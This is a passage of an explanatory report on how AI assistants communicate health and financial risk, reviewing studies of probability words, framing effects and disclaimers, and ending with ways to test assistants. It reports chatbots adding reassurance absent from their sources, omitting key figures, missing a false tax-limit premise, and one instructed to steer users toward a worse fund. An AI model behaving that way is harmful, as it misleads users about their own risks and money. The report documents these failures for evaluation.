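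### Whether a personal estimate changes behavior

Understanding a risk and acting on it are different outcomes. *Cardiovascular disease risk communication and prevention* (Bakhit, Fien and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 62 trials in which people learned about their heart risk. The table shows odds ratios, where 1 means no difference from the comparison group, which typically received usual care.

| Outcome | Odds ratio | 95% range |
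|---|---|---|
| Accurate idea of own risk | 2.31 | 1.63 to 3.27 |
| Stopped smoking | 1.00 | 0.65 to 1.54 |
| Became more active | 1.05 | 0.91 to 1.21 |
| Improved diet | 1.50 | 1.21 to 1.86 |
| Started, changed or kept to preventive drugs | 1.45 | 1.00 to 2.11 |

If 20 in 100 people would have started the drugs anyway, an odds ratio of 1.45 means about 27 would start them after hearing their risk. People seem more willing to take a pill than to stop smoking or start exercising.

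Blood pressure fell by an average of 1.67 points. The trials described earlier suggest that a 5-point drop prevents about 10% of major cardiovascular events. At that rate, a 1.67-point drop would prevent about 3.5%, or roughly 4 events per 1,000 people with the 55-year-old's risk. That would be worthwhile across a population, but few individuals would notice a difference.

These modest effects may be overestimates. In 22 of the 62 trials, people received more than a risk estimate, such as counseling or exercise sessions, and many outcomes were self-reported. The diet result is especially doubtful. One study in an older review, *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates to healthcare professionals*, measured vitamin C in the blood instead of asking people what they ate, and found no significant effect.

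*Can Communicating Personalised Disease Risk Promote Healthy Behaviour Change?* (French, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) examined nine systematic reviews covering 36 studies of smoking, diet, exercise and drinking. None of the reviews concluded that the effects were strong or consistent, but there were some promising exceptions. Smokers who took a breathing test and learned their "lung age" were 2.12 times as likely to quit (range 1.24 to 3.62). Smokers who learned their genetic risk were 1.55 times as likely to have quit after two to six months, but only 1.03 times as likely by the last follow-up.

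One likely reason is that a risk estimate tells people there is a problem without convincing them they can do anything about it. French and colleagues cite a review of general risk messages, not personal ones. Messages that raised people's sense of risk changed their behavior by a small amount, 0.23 standard deviations on average. The change was 0.45 when the messages also strengthened people's belief that the recommended action would work and that they could manage it.

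The Making Numbers Meaningful project found a similar gap in research on formats. For single probabilities, Ancker and colleagues collected 282 findings on how large or worrying a risk seems, but only 67 on intentions or behavior. Only the "1 in X" form, anecdotes and gain-loss framing had moderate or strong evidence of changing what people do or intend to do. Ancker and colleagues explain that many communication studies measure an immediate response rather than later behavior. A format that makes a risk feel bigger therefore won't necessarily change what people do.

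### False reassurance and needless alarm

People can also act on the wrong impression. Nguyen reports that patients often see a fracture risk of 20% or more as low or intermediate, and that only about 30% of people who later had a fracture had thought their risk was raised.

Users can also be too reassured by a number they understand correctly. A 35-year-old smoker with a 10-year heart attack risk of 12 in 1,000 may conclude that smoking is doing him little harm, but the estimate leaves out lung cancer and everything that happens after he turns 45. An assistant should say what a low estimate doesn't cover, especially when the user seems to be treating it as permission to continue a harmful habit.

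Needless alarm often comes from the format of the estimate. Nguyen notes concerns that heart age can make low-risk people disproportionately anxious. A high estimate with no mention of treatment may also leave people feeling helpless, so the assistant should mention the main options in the same reply. For example, if it tells someone that their fracture risk is 20%, it should add that treatment could lower the risk to 10%, which gives them a choice to make.

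An accurate number sometimes makes people less worried and less inclined to act. If the 55-year-old had feared his risk was 50 in 100, hearing "12 in 100" might make him less willing to take the drug. Whether that is a failure depends on the estimate's purpose.

### Informing a choice or changing behavior

French and colleagues say personal risk scores are often meant to motivate people at high risk to change their behavior. In the plain-language summary of Cochrane's decision aid review, *Decision aids help people who are facing health treatment or screening decisions*, the question is instead whether people choose the option that reflects what is most important to them.

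The two aims can lead to opposite judgments of the same result. In the statin trial described earlier, more people chose the drug after seeing the relative risk reduction than after seeing absolute figures. Someone campaigning to increase statin use would prefer the relative figure, while someone trying to inform people would reject it because it raised uptake regardless of people's priorities.

There is a serious case for persuasion. Smoking kills many smokers, many smokers want to quit, and neutral information about their risk has done little to help them. Any wording an assistant chooses also influences people somewhat, even if it is meant to be neutral.

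But few decisions are as one-sided as smoking. Whether a 3-in-100 benefit is worth a daily pill for ten years depends on how much a person minds taking it, which the assistant can find out only by asking. The assistant can also adjust its wording for each user, as the pension company described earlier could have done, and the user never sees the versions it rejected. This influence could be considerable, judging by the experiments in which AI recommendations changed many people's minds with claims they couldn't check. A widely used assistant that habitually pushes too hard could affect millions of people, far more than a doctor who does the same.

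A reasonable rule is to inform by default and to motivate when the user asks. If someone writes "I want to quit smoking, help me stick to it", encouragement serves the user's own goal. The risk figures should stay the same in both cases. Informing and motivating also overlap more than the dispute suggests. Telling people which actions work, by how much and how to start is honest information, and it also seemed to roughly double the effect of risk messages on behavior.

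Developers face the same choice when they decide what to reward in training. If they reward an assistant when users start a treatment or buy a product, it may learn to rely on "1 in X" figures, vivid stories and one-sided framing, which have the best evidence of persuading people. Jang and colleagues rewarded comprehension instead, using another language model as the simulated patient. The method still needs testing with real people, but it shows that developers can train a chatbot to explain clearly without rewarding it for getting users to comply.

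## How well current models follow these practices

It is easy to check whether an assistant's answer follows most of the practices in the earlier sections, such as giving a number and naming the time span, but researchers have tested only a few of them. They have studied what models take words such as "rare" to mean, how the framing of a question changes the advice, whether summaries keep the numbers from their sources, and how often models add disclaimers. Most of the models they tested already have successors, and models released since mid-2026 seem to appear only in a test of investment advice.

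### What models mean by "rare" and "unlikely"

A patient who reads that a side effect is "rare" may ask a chatbot what that means. In March 2025, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker sent 800 prompts of this kind to each of four commercial models (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025). The prompts covered ten terms, including "rare", "common" and "likely", and varied in how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious. The table shows how often each model gave no number.

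| Model | All questions | Severe condition | Anxious wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 93.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 93.0% | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.9% | 38.5% | 42.8% |

If half the prompts were anxious, as the reported uncertainty ranges suggest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave no numerical estimate to about 19% of calm patients and 43% of anxious ones, although most people prefer to have a number. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer and slightly easier to read.

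In a second experiment, Jackson and colleagues told the models to answer with a single probability. The table compares these answers with the fixed meanings on European drug labels and with lay people's average answers from the review by Andreadis and colleagues.

| Term | European label | Lay people | Average of the four models | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01–0.1% | 10% | 4.2% | 1.6% and 6.0% |
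| Uncommon | 0.1–1% | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% and 15.0% |
| Common | 1–10% | 58.7% | 36.2% | 16.5% and 65.5% |
| Very common | 10% or more | 60.1% | 64.8% | 41.8% and 80.0% |

The models' estimates for "rare" were about 40 times the top of the label's range. A patient who asked one of them to explain a leaflet would still get a badly wrong idea of the risk, though a less exaggerated one than the average lay reader has. A label's terms have fixed meanings, but in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and term, the model's estimate changed significantly when the condition was more severe or the patient more anxious.

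An assistant could avoid all of this by looking up the label's scale. The study doesn't show how often the models use such words unprompted when describing a side effect, which may matter more.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested newer models, but without any medical context. It had 19 models, from small open ones such as Mistral-7B up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, turn 11 probability expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. The human figures came from a synthesis of 20 older studies. The models put the expressions in the same order as people do and matched people's numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the others higher numbers than people did. The gap was widest for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

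This mismatch can mislead readers in either direction. If a model uses "unlikely" for a somewhat higher chance than readers expect, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure them too much. In the medical test, models used "rare" for about 4% but lay people understood it as about 10%, so readers would worry too much. Petridis and colleagues also found signs that the models inflate negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones, but the extra gap was only about 2 points and could be due to chance.

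Another test measured how consistently each model converted between numbers and words. The model received a number, chose a word to describe it, and in a separate query turned that word back into a number. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error after the round trip |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 points |
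| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 points |

The best result, 4.5 points, is good for a vocabulary of about 15 distinct values, but it is still more than the 3-point benefit of the heart drug in the running example.

### Choosing a word for a known probability

An assistant that has just run a risk calculator has the opposite task, since it starts with the number. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested nine models on 100 simulated predictions. Each prediction was a list of 100 estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, scattered around a central value between 5% and 95%. The models chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for the uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The researchers repeated each prediction ten times in each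 of six settings, including cancer, floods and restaurant tips, and at ten levels of randomness.

The consistency score is how often a model picks the same phrase for the same input. The calibration score measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values, and it is lower if the model never uses some of the phrases. A perfect score on either is 1.

GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration on likelihood, and it was off from what experts mean by the phrases by only 8 percentage points on average. Two versions of Qwen3 followed, with calibration scores of 0.78 and 0.70. Llama 3, Mistral, Olmo 3, Gemma 3, a small DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 mini did worse, and some were off from the experts' meanings by as much as 41 points. Most of these are small open models that few people consult about their health, so the paper's title describes them better than it describes GPT-5.4,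 the only large commercial model in the test.

On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 got 0.37. Picking at random among four of the seven phrases would score about the same. The models mostly used "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain" regardless of the data. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because the simulated predictions didn't differ much. For a central value of 45%, the widest list spread about 14 points either side and the narrowest about 3, so calling both "somewhat certain" isn't absurd. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread itself instead of the sample size behind it, GPT-5.4 rose to 0.57.

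Giving the models the central value and the sample size didn't improve their scores, so the models' difficulty was in choosing the phrase. If an assistant must use a word, software can pick it from a fixed table. Giving a range, such as "between 10 and 14 in 100", avoids the problem.

### Framing in the user's question

Users describe the same odds in different ways. One may write that an operation has a 60% chance of working, and another that it has a 40% chance of not working. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 240 invented decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes. Each decision appeared with four chances of success (20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and three wordings (gain, loss and neutral), for a total of 2,880 prompts. The models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to each proposed action and rated its risk from 1 to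 5.

| Model | Advice that differed between gain and loss wording |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63.3% |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% |

The models' answers changed in 32.4% of cases when the prompt gave the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, or in about 27% without GPT-4o mini. Only 0.6% of cases flipped between "yes" and "no". In most of the other changed cases, the answer went from "uncertain" to "no" or from "yes" to "uncertain". Either shift could still put off a user who was leaning towards an operation. The wording also affected the risk rating about five times as much when the chance of success was 20% as when it was 80%.

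A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so some variation is normal. Zhang and colleagues measured this variation in GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 of the scenarios rewritten to sound like real chat messages. Repeating a prompt changed the answer 7.1% of the time, and switching the frame changed it 34.3% of the time. The rates for individual models are less certain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its advice more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on these scenarios (32.0% of cases versus 14.1%), but less often in the main test.

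Two remedies reduced how often models changed their advice when a probability was framed differently. Telling the models to work out the complementary probability and ignore the framing lowered the rate from 34.2% to 22.8%. Writing both probabilities into the prompt lowered it to 6.7%, about the level of ordinary variation. So when a user writes "there's a 40% chance it fails", the assistant should restate this as "60 in 100 succeed and 40 in 100 fail" before it advises. However, the benchmark measures only whether the advice is stable, so a model that gave everyone the same bad advice would get a perfect score.

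More background information seems to be a weaker remedy for framing effects. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), models chose between a safe option and a gamble after opening up to four of seven information cards. Access to the cards narrowed the gap between choices under gain and loss wording in most models. But the gap was within 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit, clearly larger in 10, and inconclusive in 6. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points.

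All six models answer without reasoning first, and the paper cites a finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models are largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. That finding may not carry over to advice, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, changed their advice in a third of Zhang and colleagues' cases. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues allowed the answer "uncertain", and 98% of the changes involved it, while a choice between a safe option and a gamble has no middle option.

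Loaded questions have a smaller effect. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) tested questions about whether a treatment works, in technical and plain language. For example, "Does adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy work for uterine carcinosarcoma?" became "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" With plain questions, models' answers agreed 75.5% of the time when the framing stayed the same (the baseline) and 71.9% when it varied. With technical questions, the figures were 76.1% and 71.5%, so plain language didn't make the models easier to sway. The baseline may be more worrying, because about a quarter of the answers disagreed even without a change in framing.

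All three studies varied the wording of the question. None tested how models frame the odds in their own answers, including how often they give the odds of both the good and the bad outcome without being asked.

### Keeping the numbers from a source

A reliable risk figure doesn't help users if the assistant leaves it out. In *Explicit Prompting Unlocks Evidence Transfer in LLM-Generated Medical Risk Summaries*, Ahamed, Ash and Matthews asked ChatGPT-4 to explain the risks of six procedures, including chemotherapy, CT scans and liver biopsy, as a doctor would to an average patient. For each procedure, they had a Harvard Health article for patients and a scientific paper with figures that the article lacked. They listed 50 items that a summary could take from the papers, 30 of them numbers.

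When given the paper alone, ChatGPT left out every percentage. The chemotherapy paper reported weakness in 95% of patients, fatigue in 90% and nausea in 77%, but the summary said that patients "may feel very tired or weak, have nausea, vomiting, or lose their hair". It also added reassurance that wasn't in the paper, such as "Most side effects can be managed". When given both documents with the same request, ChatGPT included none of the 50 items. When the request named both documents and allowed the model to use details from the paper, it included 47 of them, among them 27 of the 30 numbers. GPT-5 gave nearly the same results.

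The researchers ran each condition only once per model, and a second person checked the coding for only one of the six procedures. The models may also have left numbers out because they were asked for a simple explanation, but the result is still useful because many lay users ask for one. A developer can fix the omission with one sentence in the assistant's standing instructions, but more numbers aren't automatically better. The 95% figure describes the patients in one paper, and their drugs and doses may differ from the user's, so the assistant should say which patients the figure comes from.

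Radiation from medical scans is a good test case because the risks are tiny and people tend to fear them. Gutowski, Carrion and Badawy (2026), in *Talking risk*, write that no earlier study had evaluated whether language models could communicate these risks well to consumers. The closest work measured patients' opinions of the answers but did not test their understanding. In *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, 328 patients at hospitals in the United States, Switzerland and Lebanon each rated two answers to a question about radiation risk, without knowing which came from ChatGPT-3.5 and which from an official institution. On a 7-point scale, they rated ChatGPT 0.70 points higher for satisfaction, 0.65 for trust, 0.51 for reassurance and 0.27 for ease of understanding. As the prenatal screening study showed, liking an explanation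 is poor evidence of understanding it, and a more reassuring answer is better only if the reassurance is justified.

More recent chatbots do well on medical content but less well on explaining it. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* examined 110 first answers from five public chatbots in late May 2026, on questions about blood vessel disease and surgery. Of these, 107 got the top score for agreement with guidelines, and none received the most serious safety flag. But the answers were hard to read, gave readers few ways to check them, and only partly explained how a decision should depend on the patient.

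No published study appears to have tested whether assistants describe a treatment's benefit in relative or absolute terms. This is the most serious gap, because relative reductions strongly affect what people choose. Few trial reports give both kinds of figure, so a model that repeats its source will often repeat "cuts the risk by 25%" without the baseline risk.

### Disclaimers and warnings

Older models often reminded people that they weren't doctors. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) collected 500 common medical questions from search data and symptom checkers, and asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said the model wasn't a medical professional and couldn't replace one.

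| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | GPT-3.5 Turbo only |
| 2023 | 12.4% | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Several, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| 2025 | 0.97% | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

The starting figure comes from one model, and models varied widely. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 2.5%. Across all years, disclaimers were rarest in answers about emergencies (4.8%) and drug safety and interactions (2.5%), where a mistake could do the most harm. The count leaves out advice such as "I suggest you consult your physician", so more than 0.97% of answers may have included some caution. The answers were collected through the companies' programming interfaces, which don't show the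 "AI can make mistakes" line that users see below a chat.

Current models can differ widely in how often they give disclaimers. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro with questions from invented patients who had an unruptured brain aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that may never burst. Some patients feared a burst and others feared the treatment. GPT-5.4 almost never gave a disclaimer, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave one in more than 93% of answers.

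What patients feared also changed how the models wrote. When patients feared a rupture rather than treatment, GPT-5.4 used fewer hedging words (1.03 per 100 words, compared with 1.35) and cited guidelines more often (56% of answers, compared with 38%). In the same situation, Gemini 3 Pro opened with sympathy more often (85% of answers, compared with 40%) and with its recommendation less often (4.5%, compared with 30%). Sympathy is welcome, but the recommendation should still be easy for a frightened reader to find.

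Sharma and colleagues want companies to make disclaimers compulsory in every medical answer, but the experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives little reason to expect this to help people decide when to rely on an answer. Warnings during the conversation may not stop people either. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), a participant asked a chatbot about short-term share trading, and warnings appeared about unverified stock tips and personalised investment advice. The participant then named an amount and a holding period and asked for a day-by-day trading plan with exact prices. This is only one case, but it suggests that even a well-placed warning can't make up for a bad answer. It would be more useful to know how often models name the particular weakness of an estimate, such as a missing cholesterol reading, but nobody seems to have counted.

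### Answers about money

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies. It uses data from a large American survey in which 41% of 3,712 households gave a different answer when asked again two years later how much financial risk they were willing to take. The researchers drew 800 of the survey's households and asked seven models what share of each one's savings should be in stocks. They asked twice, changing only the answer to the risk question. The table shows the average change in the recommended share.

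| Model | When the household's answer had changed | When the prompt was identical |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.1 points | 1.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 27.4 points | 2.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32.2 points | 1.0 points |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34.3 points | 4.2 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 34.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.1 points | 0.6 points |

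For someone with £10,000, one answer on a four-point scale moves £2,400 to £3,500 into or out of shares. Some of the households had truly changed their minds about risk, and advice should reflect that, but much of the difference is noise. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the swings would be 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller if the models weighted the answer by its reliability.

Telling the models that a client's answer was unreliable had the side effect of pulling cautious clients towards a standard portfolio. The recommended share for clients unwilling to take any risk rose from 4% to 22%. Asking one clarifying question worked much better. In a scripted test, it cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected the answer, and the models still responded when the client confirmed a real change.

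Models also tend to neglect what a person can afford to lose. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models' investment advice depends almost entirely on stated risk tolerance and gives too little weight to age, income, time horizon and how soon the person may need the money. Neglecting the time horizon is a serious mistake because the chance of a loss depends heavily on it.

Cautious advice can also cost users money. King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (2026) reports a study in which 190 professional advisers and nine models, including versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, chose portfolios for the same ten fictional wealthy clients. Most of the models chose safer portfolios than the advisers did. Over 20 years, £100,000 would grow to an estimated £189,100 with the most cautious model and £230,700 with the average adviser, or £190,300 if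 the adviser charged an annual fee of 1%. Some newer models took more risk than the advisers, and one version of GPT-5.2 closely matched them overall, so it isn't safe to generalise that AI is too cautious.

Assistants can also fail to correct a false premise. The UK consumer organisation Which? asked ChatGPT and Copilot how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", although the limit on these tax-free accounts is £20,000. Neither corrected the figure, and both gave advice that could lead someone to break the tax rules.

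These studies evaluate assistants' recommendations or factual accuracy. None measures whether an assistant tells people how likely a loss is, how large it could be and over what period, so they provide no evidence on how well current models explain investment risk.

### How to test an assistant

A developer, regulator or journalist could test an assistant with four tools that together cover most of the gaps above. Testers should start with questions that real people ask. Sharma and colleagues took theirs from search data, and Which? took the 15 questions in *Make money make sense* from search trends. Some questions should leave out an important fact or contain a mistake, as the ISA question did.

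In a paired-prompt test, the tester sends two versions of a question that differ in one respect. In some pairs the answer should stay the same, and in others it should change. Both kinds are necessary because an assistant that gave everyone identical advice would pass a test that included only pairs where the answer should stay the same.

| Version A | Version B | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| "12 in 100 people like me have a heart attack" | "88 in 100 people like me don't have one" | Same advice |
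| A calm question | The same question from a frightened user | Same numbers |
| "The drug cuts my risk of 12 in 100 by 25%" | "The drug cuts my risk from 12 to 9 in 100" | Same benefit, 3 in 100 |
| "My risk is 12 in 100. The drug cuts it by 25%" | "My risk is 12 in 1,000. The drug cuts it by 25%" | Benefit falls from 3 in 100 to 3 in 1,000 |
| "I won't need this £10,000 for ten years" | "I need this £10,000 next year" | Less in shares |

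Testers should run each prompt in several fresh conversations, because a difference counts as an effect only if it is larger than the ordinary variation between runs. Repeated runs allowed Zhang and colleagues to distinguish 34% from 7%. They also expose rare failures. If an assistant leaves out the time span in 5% of its answers, a tester has about a 36% chance of missing the fault in 20 runs (0.95²⁰) and about a 5% chance in 60. Testers should use the same app as the public, since its hidden instructions and the user's saved data may change the answers, and repeat the test after each update.

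A format checklist should consist of things a reader can count. In Ahamed and colleagues' study, two coders agreed perfectly on whether particular facts appeared in a summary. Zhang and colleagues' three raters agreed only moderately on how risky or how certain an answer sounded.

| Check | Published tests of assistants |
|---|---|
| Gives a number and not only a word | Jackson and colleagues; Ahamed and colleagues |
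| Names the event, the time span and the group | None known |
| Avoids "1 in X" and keeps one denominator | None known |
| Gives the risk with and without the option | None known |
| States both the good outcome and the bad one | None known for answers, only for questions |
| Explains a test result with nested counts | None known for format |
| Says what makes this estimate uncertain | Only for general disclaimers and set phrases |
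| Adds a safety margin to any "smallest change" | None known |

**Lay readers' comprehension.** An answer can pass every check and still confuse people, so the final test has to measure what readers understand and do. The tester shows each reader one version of the answer and asks questions that have a correct reply, such as how many of 100 people the drug would help. A trial needs about 150 readers per version to have a good chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct. The readers should include people with weak number skills, who are easy to miss in online samples. A second model can take the same test to screen early drafts cheaply, but it may reply correctly when people would be confused.

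When one option is plainly better, an assistant can be judged by which option people choose. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) describes an experiment in which 3,700 people chose between two funds that tracked the same index, one of which paid more in every possible outcome. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who chose correctly fell from 64% to 34%. Telling people that the bank had a financial interest in their choice made no difference, so a review that only checked for a disclosure would have missed the problem.
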